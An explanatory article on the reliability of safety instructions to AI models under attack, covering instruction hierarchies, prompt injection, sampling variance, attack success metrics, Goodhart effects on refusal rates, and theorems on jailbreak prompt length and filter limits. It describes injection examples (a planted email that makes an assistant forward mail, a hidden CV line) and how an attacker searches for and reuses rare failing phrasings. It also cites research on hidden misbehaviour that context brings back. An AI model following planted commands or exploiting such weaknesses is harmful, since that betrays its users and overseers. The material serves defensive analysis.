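# How far a safety instruction to an AI model can be relied on under attack

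## What it means to rely on a safety instruction

A safety instruction is a rule that a developer tells or trains an AI model to follow, such as refusing a kind of request or ignoring commands found in documents. Many deployed systems depend on such rules for part of their safety. For example, a firm might give its staff a mail assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text piece by piece. The assistant can read the inbox, send messages and forward files, and its developers have told it in plain English never to forward a confidential file to anyone outside the firm. Compliance means acting as the rule says on a given occasion. The firm relies on the instruction to the extent that nothing else would stop a confidential file from leaving.

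The mail assistant is an agent, a model that can act by calling programs, known as tools. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes how this works. A message from the developer lists the tools. The model calls one by generating a message addressed to it, the program runs, and its result is added to the conversation as a new message. The model then runs again on the longer conversation, and this repeats until it hands control back. Every email that the assistant opens therefore becomes part of its input. Some calls, such as sending an email, are difficult or impossible to undo.

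### Where the rule lives

The firm's developers would normally put their rule in the system prompt, text that comes before the conversation and that users typically do not see. The company that makes the model can also train a rule into it. Its engineers collect example conversations in which the right response is a refusal, then adjust the model's parameters until such responses become likely. A system prompt also works only because training has made the model likely to follow it.

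Problems arise when the texts in a model's input conflict. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, opened with a case much like the firm's, in which an email assistant reads a message containing a stranger's planted command and forwards the user's mail to the stranger. The researchers, all at OpenAI, attributed this to the lack of any ranking among instructions, since models at the time often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. They proposed ranking instructions by source, with the developer's system message at the top, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs, and the results of tools. Under this scheme, the model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is compatible with the higher ones, such as a customer's request that a car-sales bot speak Spanish. It should ignore an instruction that conflicts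 with them, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking with two kinds of example. In the first, they split a compound request into compatible instructions, placed these at different levels of the ranking, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, the instructions conflicted, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. As a shortcut, they treated every instruction in a web page as one to ignore. Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and robustness to jailbreaks rose by over 30% even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests. The gains are changes in rates on selected benchmarks, and the model is now long out of date.

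OpenAI has kept the ranking. Its 2025 Spec has five levels of authority: root (fixed rules that nobody can override), system, developer, user and guideline. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction delegates some to them. In the mail assistant example, the firm's rule is at the developer level and the employee's request is at the user level, while an incoming email has no authority of its own. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, as explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. However, one change affects agents, because the principle on controlling side effects moved from root to user level, where a user can explicitly override it.

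According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI does not equate faithfulness to human intent with literal obedience, and wants the model to use judgement when it does not fully understand that intent. This is sensible for ordinary work, but it also makes the model's behaviour depend more on how it interprets the context, some of which an attacker can supply.

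A published ranking of instructions describes how a developer wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several reasons why the company's models fall short of the Spec: training lags behind the text, training sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, no training process covers every situation, and a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reported the same admission about current models when the October edition appeared. Published research on training is also less fine-grained than the developers' documents. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a method for five levels because, according to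 the paper, no published method had gone beyond three or four. Developers' in-house methods may go further.

### One stream of tokens

The model has to apply this ranking to input that arrives as a single sequence. The application converts every message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them, using special tokens to mark where each type of message begins. The application sets these role labels, so it can label an incoming email correctly. But the label affects the output only because the model has learned to give it weight, and no separate mechanism prevents the text below it from influencing the output.

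David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that inside an LLM there are no data or instructions, only the next token. A database engine, by contrast, can keep commands and data apart. Training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking for it which part is data, adds a distinction that the technology does not inherently have. He concludes that developers may never fully solve prompt injection. His caution is appropriate, because an argument from how the technology works gives a reason to expect failures but no estimate of how many.

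### Sampling and temperature

A model does not compute one fixed reply. At each step it assigns a score z to every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the tokens. At T = 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

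Suppose a reply can start with only two tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer, and the refusal token scores 4 points higher. The model then picks the answer token about once in 56 draws at temperature T = 1, and about once in 3,000 at T = 0.5. One employee can get a refusal and the next can get the file, even though the request, the model and the safety instruction are the same. Compliance with a given request therefore has a probability. The per-attempt probability, p, is the chance that one attempt on a particular request breaks the rule.

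Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how consistently four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters respond to the same harmful request. He sent each model 876 harmful requests under 20 settings (four temperatures with five random seeds each) and had another model label every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once. With Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed between seeds for 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Changing the seed should have no effect at temperature 0, and Larsen attributes the changes there to tiny differences in floating-point arithmetic on graphics processors and to noise in the labelling.

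Instability varied widely with the type of request. By his threshold, 89.3% of the copyright-related requests were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. The models also refused requests with obviously harmful words more consistently than others. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because the outputs there were less coherent, so a higher temperature did not always mean more failures. The models were small, and the requests contained no added attack. Still, a tester who asks only once can get an unrepresentative response. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single sample agreed with the majority label 92.5% of the time, pooled over all temperatures.

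### Attacks, and how testers count them

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its safety instruction forbids. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's commands. It is direct when the attacker types it into the application, and indirect when the attacker plants it in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. In David C's example of an indirect injection, a job applicant hides a line in a CV instructing the recruiter's screening model to approve the application.

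The categories overlap. An employee who talks the mail assistant into sending out a confidential file has jailbroken it, and Wallace and colleagues would call the same act a direct injection, because it overrides the developer's instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack a jailbreak if it goes against the wishes of the model's designer and an injection if it goes against those of the user. Indirect injection adds the most possible attackers for the firm, because the employee using the assistant may be honest and the attacker can be anyone who knows the firm's email addresses.

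Testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested requests or scenarios in which the attack worked. With n requests q₁ to qₙ, and one response yᵢ to each,

ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ J(qᵢ, yᵢ)

where J is the judge, the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as a success (1) or not (0). If the attacker gets several attempts, a request usually counts as soon as one of them succeeds, so the figure grows with the number of attempts.

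An attack's measured success rate can depend more on the judge, the method used to decide whether a response counts as a success, than on the attack itself. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests and compared several judges. One was a keyword check that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and another was a language model that scores whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. Translating the requests into languages that are rare in training data succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to the keyword check, but in only 4 according to the model judge. When the researchers read the final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 of 50 just translated the request back into English.

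The judges other than the keyword check are not uniformly strict. An attack that wraps the request in a fictional story succeeded 56 times out of 150 according to the model judge, but never according to a third judge, a trained classifier. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to settle which was right. They also gave Llama 2 the same 50 requests with no attack added, repeating each one 100 times at temperature 0.8. Llama 2 failed on every request according to the keyword check and on half of them according to the model judge. In the main test, which used one response to each of these requests, neither judge had found any failures.

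It is easier to judge whether the mail assistant broke its rule than whether text is harmful, because a program can check the outgoing mail for the file. But a reported attack success rate still applies only to the judge, number of attempts, set of requests and temperature used to measure it.

### Rate claims and for-all claims

People can mean two different things when they call a system safe against some event. Let x be everything in the model's input, and let M be the model, which samples an output y. Let S(y) be what the surrounding software does when it receives y, and let B be the set of forbidden outcomes, here those in which a confidential file reaches an outside address. Let D be a probability distribution over inputs, such as the mix of office requests and known attacks in a test.

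A rate claim has the form

Pr[ S(y) ∈ B ] ≤ ε, where x is drawn from D and y from M(x).

In words: on inputs drawn from D, the forbidden event happens in at most a fraction ε of cases. A for-all claim has the form

S(y) ∉ B for every possible output y.

Whatever the model puts out, the forbidden event does not happen. The second formula contains no distribution, no probability and no M.

A rate claim is weak because it depends on D, the distribution of test inputs. The overall rate is an average of the per-attempt probabilities, Σ D(x) · p(x), so each input contributes only D(x) · p(x). If D gives an input a weight of ε or less, the overall rate can stay within the bound even when p(x) = 1 for that input. Suppose ε is one in a thousand, and a certain wording of a planted email turns up once in a million test inputs. That wording could work every time and add only one in a million to the measured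 rate. An attacker who finds it will send nothing else, and the instruction will fail every time. The bound still holds for D, but the inputs the firm receives no longer follow D.

A safety instruction can support only a rate claim, because it works by changing the probabilities in M. Above temperature 0, the sampling formula gives every token some chance unless the operator cuts off the unlikely ones. At temperature 0, there is still no proof of which token will be most probable for an untested input. To get a for-all claim, the firm has to change S. For example, its mail server could compare the label on each attachment with the recipient's address and block the forbidden combination. This is an enforced limit, a restriction that ordinary software applies outside the model.

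Nasr and colleagues note that formal security properties usually cover all possible attackers with a given amount of computing power. A claim about every output covers every attacker who works through the model, since the attacker's text can only change which y comes out. The claim protects the firm only if the labels and the software are right and B contains what the firm fears. For example, a check on attachments does not stop the assistant from pasting a file's contents into the body of a message.

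A low failure rate is often good enough. If the worst outcome is a clumsy reply to a customer, one failure in a thousand is acceptable and no proof is needed. David C thinks an LLM may be a poor choice for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk. For systems that call tools, he wants designers to focus on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that constrains what the system can do.

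Anyone who relies on the instruction alone needs to know how often it fails and whether that rate holds when an attacker chooses the inputs. Developers of defences have mostly worked on the first question, and mostly with a static test set, a fixed collection of known attacks. Answering the second requires adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or optimises against the particular defence. Nasr and colleagues argue that robustness should be measured against the strongest adaptive attacker, and that building a good defence looks easier than it is when opponents are fixed or have few resources.

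## Goodhart's law applied to refusal rates

Developers want a model that does no harm under attack, but they can't observe that directly. They can instead measure a refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model declines or, for an agent, the share of planted commands that it ignores. The refusal rate is a proxy for that goal, and proxies often get worse once people act on them. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, writing that a pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording, in which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

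Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In their basic model, a "regulator" chooses among possible states of a system by how each state scores on the proxy. When the proxy is a refusal rate, the regulator is the developer, who chooses among versions of an AI model.

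Published work connects these variants to attacks on language models only loosely. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists adaptive jailbreaks under the adversarial variant, alongside models that game their evaluations. It describes its entries as candidate analogues, not diagnoses, because a successful jailbreak alone does not show which mechanism was responsible. Its entries for the other three variants cover issues such as sensitivity to prompt format and overfitting to benchmarks. The explanations below of how those three apply to refusal rates are extrapolations from their definitions.

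### The four variants

Suppose a developer compares several versions of a model on 500 harmful requests and releases the one with the highest refusal rate. The winner is probably better than average, and probably also lucky. This is regressional Goodhart: anyone who selects by an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when the measure M equals the goal G plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed:

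E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[G] − E[Z]) · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z))

If every version fails on about 5% of such requests, chance gives each measured rate a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. If the true rates have the same standard deviation, they account for half of the variance in the measured rates, and on average half of the winner's lead will disappear on a fresh set of requests. A fresh test corrects only for luck, not for other differences between refusals in a test and safety under attack.

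Extremal Goodhart arises when selection pushes the proxy outside the range where anyone has checked it against the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that underestimates wind speeds above its design limit. Among models that refuse between 60% and 90% of harmful requests, a higher rate may well go with a better general ability to recognise harm. Between 99% and 100%, the difference may depend mainly on how a version handles the last few test items. Larsen found that models refuse requests containing obviously harmful words more consistently than other requests, so a version could get a near-perfect score on a bluntly worded test set mostly by reacting to those words.

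*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates causal Goodhart with someone who carries an umbrella around to make it rain. Similarly, a developer can raise a model's refusal rate by training it to refuse more of everything, which does not make it better at recognising a disguised harmful request. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless requests and complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% and complied with 0.30%. These figures fit causal Goodhart but don't prove it, since a comparison across models does not show what happens when a developer raises one model's refusal rate.

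In the adversarial variant, another agent breaks the link between proxy and goal in pursuit of its own goals. A jailbreaker fits this general description but fits Manheim and Garrabrant's detailed models less well. In some of these models, the other agent acts before the regulator chooses, in order to exploit the choice. In others, it responds to an incentive the regulator has set, as in the story of the colonial officials who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. Someone attacking a chatbot usually doesn't care which version the developer picks, and acts after that choice by choosing inputs. Demski and Garrabrant add that adversaries have a reason to wait until testing is over, which makes this variant the hardest to notice early.

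### When selecting on a measure backfires

How much damage selection does depends on how the error in the measure is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ, and at first assumes that ξ is independent of G. If ε² = Var(ξ) / Var(G), the correlation between M and G over all candidates is 1/√(1 + ε²). The paper then keeps only the top fraction α of candidates by M, and calculates the correlation between M and G and the average value of G among them.

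If G and ξ both follow normal distributions, selection is mostly harmless. Normal distributions have thin tails, so enormous errors are extremely rare, and a very high M is more likely to come from a fairly high G and a moderate error. The average G therefore keeps rising as the selection gets stricter. The correlation among the remaining candidates falls towards zero, but very slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang see no real problem as long as α stays above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). For an initial correlation of 0.99, that threshold is one candidate in 50 billion.

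The result is different if the error follows a power law, where the probability density falls only as x^(−β). Enormous errors are then uncommon but no longer negligible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. A candidate with G = g can reach a high threshold m only if its error is at least m − g. Under a power law, an error known to be at least x has an expected value of x + x/(β − 2), so the expected overshoot grows with x. This gives

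E[M | M ≥ m, G = g] = m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

The right-hand side falls as g rises. Among the top scorers, worse candidates needed larger errors to reach the top, and larger errors overshoot by more, so the highest scores tend to belong to the worse candidates. As selection gets stricter, the average G rises, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would be with no selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, that keeping a fraction smaller than ε can be counterproductive when errors are heavy-tailed. At a correlation of 0.99, ε is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The comparison reverses when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, because a very high M then usually comes from a very high G.

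*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are independent, and sorts outcomes by what happens to the expected value of the goal G as the threshold on M rises. In the benign case, M and G stop being correlated, but expected G still goes to its maximum. In the weak case, it stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong case it goes to its minimum. If M stays informative and expected G reaches its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, the outcome is benign whatever their covariance. The outcome was strong in an example where a heavy-tailed error tended to be largest where the goal was lowest. A lighter tail made the expected goal fall faster in that example, so tail thickness alone does not determine the outcome.

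Gao and colleagues measured a reversal of this kind in language models. They used a large reward model, a program that scores responses, as a stand-in for human judgement, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's outputs to score well on the smaller models, either by training it or by sampling many responses and keeping the best-scoring one. The large model's scores rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Under their assumptions about the noise, regressional Goodhart alone would have made both scores rise together, so something else must have contributed. The experiment shows that such reversals happen in training, but it used GPT-3-era models and tested general helpfulness, so it doesn't provide a figure for refusals.

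The tail theorems do not apply directly to refusal rates. M and G are both fractions between 0 and 1, so the error can't exceed 1 and has no long tail. The error can have a long tail if safety is measured in orders of magnitude. A version that fails once in 10,000 test requests has M = 4, and if it fails nine times in ten under attack, its G is close to 0. How common errors of that size are among a developer's candidate versions is an empirical question. The error also includes any mistakes by the judge that labels the responses.

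In both papers, someone selects candidates by M and accepts whatever errors come with them. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that they considered no malicious player. An attacker takes the version the developer has released and selects the input. The developer's test estimates the average of the per-attempt probability p(x), while the attacker gets the largest p(x) they can find. The error is now the gap between an average and something near a maximum, and the attacker tries to widen it. Thin-tailed errors across versions give no protection if p(x) varies a lot across inputs to the released version.

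### Rare bad phrasings

Take one forbidden request and all the ways to phrase it. Suppose that the safety instruction fails with probability 0.01% on 99.99% of the phrasings, and with probability 90% on the other 0.01%. The average failure rate is

0.9999 × 0.0001 + 0.0001 × 0.9 ≈ 0.00019, or about 0.019%.

At an average failure rate of 0.00019, a tester who draws 1,000 phrasings at random and takes one response to each has a (1 − 0.00019)^1000, or about 83%, chance of seeing no failures. The bad phrasings account for nearly half of that average rate, but about 90% of such 1,000-phrasing tests include none of them. An attacker who knows one bad phrasing succeeds 90% of the time.

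A second model might fail on every phrasing with the same probability, 0.019%, so an attacker would gain nothing by choosing one phrasing over another. The test would still give the same distribution of results for both models, including the 83% chance of a clean record, because it samples one response to each random phrasing and so depends only on the average failure rate. To tell the models apart, the tester has to find a bad phrasing and test it repeatedly.

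Repeating a jailbreak prompt can change how harmful the response is. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) generated ten responses to each jailbreak prompt and compared the highest and lowest harmfulness scores. Most prompts showed no difference, but for nearly one in five the scores covered the full range from 0 to 1.

Exploiting the first model takes little skill. An attacker who tries random phrasings first succeeds after about 5,300 attempts on average. There is a 47% chance that the successful phrasing is one of the bad ones, and the attacker can check by sending it again, since a second success makes this almost certain. The attacker can then reuse the phrasing or share it with others, who don't need to search. Any hint about where the bad phrasings lie shortens the search.

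*Embedded Agency* contains a result that shows how much protection a low average failure rate provides. It concerns quantilizers, decision rules that choose at random from the top fraction f of a trusted set of options. If the average error over the whole set is at most c, the average error among the options kept is at most c/f, since in the worst case all of the error is in that fraction. The same inequality applies to an attacker who can narrow the phrasings down to a fraction f. With c = 0.019%, an attacker who can only narrow them down to 1% faces an average failure rate of at most 1.9% (in the example it is 0.9%). For an attacker who can narrow them down to one in 5,300, the bound reaches 100%, so it guarantees no protection. Demski and Garrabrant compare a quantilizer to someone who picks at random from a large heap of apples containing one rotten apple and is very likely safe, whereas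 an attacker searches for the rotten one.

The numbers in the example are invented, but *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) provides some experimental support for its uneven spread of failure rates. Biroli made many random variants of each of several hundred harmful requests and sampled up to 300 responses to each variant. He fitted a distribution in which, for a typical request to three of the four instruction-tuned models, the variants' failure probabilities cluster near zero, with a tail of variants that fail much more often. The models were small (3 to 9 billion parameters), and he set the strength of the variations so that failures would be fairly common. The experiment therefore supports the uneven spread but not the example's figure of one in 10,000.

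### Tuning by developers and searching by attackers

Two pressures act on a refusal rate. The first comes from the developer, who collects known attacks, trains the model to refuse them, and measures again. Suppose the request in the example has 10 billion phrasings, so a million of them are bad, and the developer's static test set contains 1,000 of the bad ones. Training makes the model refuse those 1,000 and changes nothing else. The attack success rate on the test set falls from 90% to zero, but the average failure rate over all phrasings falls only from 0.01900% to 0.01899%, and 999,000 bad phrasings remain for an attacker to find.

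This is the pessimistic extreme, because training usually does affect other inputs, as it did for Wallace and colleagues. At the opposite extreme, the developer's 1,000 examples would teach the model to refuse all million. The developer cannot use the test set to tell where a model falls between these extremes, having trained the model on it. Attacks kept out of training give a better idea, at least for attacks of similar kinds. Researchers have since measured how far some tuned defences collapse when attackers adapt to them.

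The second pressure is the attacker's search, which does not depend on the first. Even a model that nobody has tuned to a test fails on some inputs, and an attacker can look for them. The two pressures can also interact. When a developer tunes a model against published attacks, those attacks become less useful, so a competent attacker tries others, and the developer's test set becomes less representative of real attacks.

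Fresh test data reduces the error that comes from the developer's tuning, but the model remains vulnerable to the same bad phrasings. To defend against an attacker who searches for them, the developer has to make the worst phrasings less effective, make them harder to find (for example by limiting how many attempts a user gets), or limit the damage when one works.

Some benchmarks now report ordinary refusal and resistance to attack separately. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tests each system with plain harmful prompts and then under attack, and calls the drop in the share of acceptable responses the "Resilience Gap". *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats baseline safety and jailbreak robustness as related but separate properties, which makes it harder to present a good score on plain requests as evidence of robustness. But the gap covers only the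 attacks that the benchmark includes, and it becomes another target if developers tune their models to shrink it.

### The objection from distribution shift

A sceptic could say that all this is ordinary distribution shift, in which the inputs a model receives in use come from a different distribution than its test inputs. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) takes roughly this view of benchmarks. It argues that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score can't show that a model will do well after the distribution shifts. Training on leaked test items is an extreme case of the same problem.

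The objection is correct about the arithmetic. Replacing the tester's distribution of phrasings with the attacker's raises the failure rate from 0.019% to 90%, although the model and every p(x) stay the same, and calculating this requires no further law. The four-way taxonomy also has weaknesses. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that regressional Goodhart does not resemble what the original law described. Regressional Goodhart also differs from distribution shift, since it occurs even when the test inputs and the real ones come from the same distribution.

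An attacker searches for the model's weak points, whereas ordinary shift reaches them only by chance. If a new group of employees words its requests differently, the bad phrasings might become ten times as common. The failure rate in the example would then rise to 0.10%, which the developer could discover by sampling the new requests. For the rate to reach 90% by accident, the bad phrasings would have to become 10,000 times as common. An attacker reaches that rate by searching, and switches to another bad phrasing when the developer fixes the first. The distribution of the attacker's requests therefore depends on p(x) and changes with each repair. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a milder version of this dependence, in which a recommendation algorithm changes its users' tastes and so the data it later receives. They conclude that tests on fixed datasets are very insufficient for such systems.

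How much of this matters in practice depends on the attackers. Many may paste in a published jailbreak without adapting it. They cause an ordinary shift, and a developer can estimate the resulting failure rate by testing published jailbreaks. Other attackers search for exceptions, and for them the developer needs to know the worst p(x) within their reach. Goodhart's law was originally about measures that people use for control. In that sense it covers only the developer's tuning, because attackers would search for exceptions even if nobody had measured a refusal rate.

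## Theorems on what training and filtering cannot rule out

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that the rare bad phrasings assumed in the example must exist for any model that meets certain conditions, even if safety training has made bad behaviour extremely unlikely. Other researchers have proved limits on filters, which are programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. How much these theorems matter in practice depends on whether real systems meet their conditions and on how hard it is to find the inputs shown to exist.

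### The model as a mixture

Wolf and colleagues give every sentence s a score B(s) between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. After a prompt x, the model's behaviour is the average score of its next sentence:

b(x) = E[B(s)], where s is drawn from P(· | x)

Here P is the probability distribution over texts that the model has learned. Wolf and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of two distributions:

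P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt arrives. The idea is that a model learns from many sources of text, some of them nasty, and that safety training makes α small without necessarily making it zero. A prompt then changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is continuing the text as P₋ would are

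odds after x = α / (1 − α) · P₋(x) / P₊(x)

A prompt that P₋ would be much more likely to produce than P₊ therefore moves the model towards P₋.

The theorem needs two conditions. P₋ must behave badly after every possible prompt, with an average score of at most some negative number γ. P₋ must also stay distinguishable from P₊. Each new sentence sampled from P₋ must on average add more than β to the logarithm of P₋/P₊, however long the text already is. With natural logarithms, β is measured in nats, and an increase of one nat multiplies the ratio by about 2.7.

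### The bound on prompt length

Under these conditions, for any ε > 0 there is a prompt after which the model's average score is below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof considers texts made of k sentences sampled from P₋. The sentences' contributions to log(P₋/P₊) add up, so its average over all such texts is more than βk. Some text x must have a value at least as high as this average, so P₊(x)/P₋(x) is less than e^(−βk).

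After the prompt x, the model is still a mixture, now with some weight w on P₋. Its average score differs from that of P₋ by (1 − w) times the gap between the two components' scores, and that gap can't exceed 2. Since 1 − w is smaller than the inverse of the odds,

|b(x) − b₋(x)| ≤ 2 · (1 − α)/α · P₊(x)/P₋(x)

where b₋(x) is the average score of P₋ after x. Wolf and colleagues choose k large enough to bring P₊(x)/P₋(x) down to αε/4. The difference is then less than ε, and because b₋(x) is at most γ, the model's score is below γ + ε. Solving e^(−βk) = αε/4 for k gives the length. (αε/2 would be small enough, so the bound is slightly longer than it has to be.)

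Suppose the bad component P₋ starts with a weight α of one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt adds 0.5 nats to its log odds. The log odds start at about −13.8, so 28 sentences bring the odds to about even. P₋ has about 2% of the weight after 20 sentences and 99% after 37. If the developer cuts α a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the attacker needs log(1000)/0.5, or about 14, more sentences to reach even odds, which makes the prompt about 50% longer.

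Other precautions also only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the developer samples n responses and releases the best-behaved one, the bound on the prompt's length grows by log(n)/β, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses again adds 14 sentences. A system prompt raises the bound roughly in proportion to its own length, although the proof then needs further assumptions about how similar the components are. In a conversation, the model's polite refusals count as evidence for P₊ and shift the odds back towards it, so the user has to write more in total.

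Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the true P₋ from a model, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to display the bad side of a behaviour. For the Llama family they estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20, far more than the 0.5 in the example. The fitted value of log(1/α)/β for agreeableness was about 3 sentences, close to the length at which the model's behaviour changed. A default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The behaviours tested (agreeableness and hostility to immigration) are not those that developers work hardest to suppress, so the 3-sentence figure may not apply to dangerous requests.

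The estimate of β was about five times higher for the chat model than for the version without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback lowers α but also raises β, by making the bad component easier to distinguish from the rest. If so, the second effect would counteract the first, because a higher β shortens the prompt an attacker needs.

### Where the mixture theorem may not apply

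The theorem applies only if the model can be described as a mixture with a component that keeps misbehaving after every prompt. This is a stronger condition than the paper's abstract gives, which describes the result as covering any behaviour that has a finite probability of occurring. For example, a model might break its rule in one sentence per million, whatever the prompt. The bad behaviour has a positive probability, but no prompt makes it more likely, and the theorem does not cover this model. If the model had a component of weight α that always misbehaved, it would produce n bad sentences in a row with probability at least α. It actually does so with probability 10^(−6n), which falls below any fixed α as n grows. Real models do respond to context, which makes the mixture a plausible picture of them, but the theorem assumes that a particular model has such a component and does not prove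 it.

If training removed the component altogether, α would be zero and the bound infinite. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue that common training methods only reweight outputs and so leave every previously possible output possible. In their experiments, the rate of harmful outputs fell as filters were given more queries, but levelled off above zero. However, they used keywords to identify harmful outputs, and Nguyen and colleagues found that keyword checks can overcount badly, so the plateau could partly be a measurement error.

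*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives better evidence that training can hide a behaviour without removing it. It studied models that had picked up broadly bad behaviour from fine-tuning on narrow examples, such as insecure code. Three remedies, including further training on harmless data, could make the models pass standard evaluations, but contextual cues could still bring the misbehaviour back. This is what a small positive α would look like, although the researchers had introduced the behaviour themselves.

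A limit on prompt length could also block the construction, as Wolf and colleagues mention. With a maximum of 20 sentences, the bad component in the worked example never gets past about 2% of the weight. However, their lengths are upper bounds on what an attack needs, so a shorter prompt may still work under a cap, even though the theorem no longer proves it. An assistant that reads long documents also can't have a cap of 20 sentences.

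The theorem also concerns only the average score of the next sentence. A long harmful answer requires the model to continue past that sentence, and Wolf and colleagues note that covering such answers would mean scoring larger blocks of text, with different values of α and β. The theorem does not apply to software outside the model. For example, a mail server that blocks confidential attachments does so regardless of which component wrote the email.

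### Filters that judge meaning

If training can't guarantee good outputs, a developer might instead block bad outputs after the model produces them. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments against expecting such filtering to provide a guarantee.

Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Suppose a filter has to block any code that would delete a user's files. A program might run a calculation and delete the files if the calculation ever finishes. To classify the program correctly, the filter must determine whether the calculation finishes, which no algorithm can do for all calculations. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) uses Gödel's theorem to reach a similar conclusion about guardrails.

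Glukhov and colleagues concede that the result does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and produce outputs of limited length. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, define the limit more exactly. For a model that can produce any finite string, a filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, every filter is wrong about infinitely many strings, so a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

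Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem gives no positive lower bound on the average error, so a filter could be wrong about infinitely many strings and still be right about 99.9999% of the strings it checks. If output length is limited, an exact filter exists in principle, as an enormous lookup table of every possible output. A monitor that sees each action of a running program and can stop it can also enforce a policy exactly, provided that the policy names the forbidden actions. For the mail assistant, blocking a forbidden message is easier than determining in advance whether a piece of code would send one.

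The second argument of Glukhov and colleagues does cover outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answer on request, that the user can decode it, and that the filter must treat an encoded forbidden text as forbidden. Any string might then be a forbidden text in some code, so a filter that sees only the output and does not know the user's code must block everything or nothing. This does not contradict the lookup table of Amer and colleagues, because their policy is a fixed list of strings, while for Glukhov and colleagues whether a string is forbidden depends on what its reader can decode.

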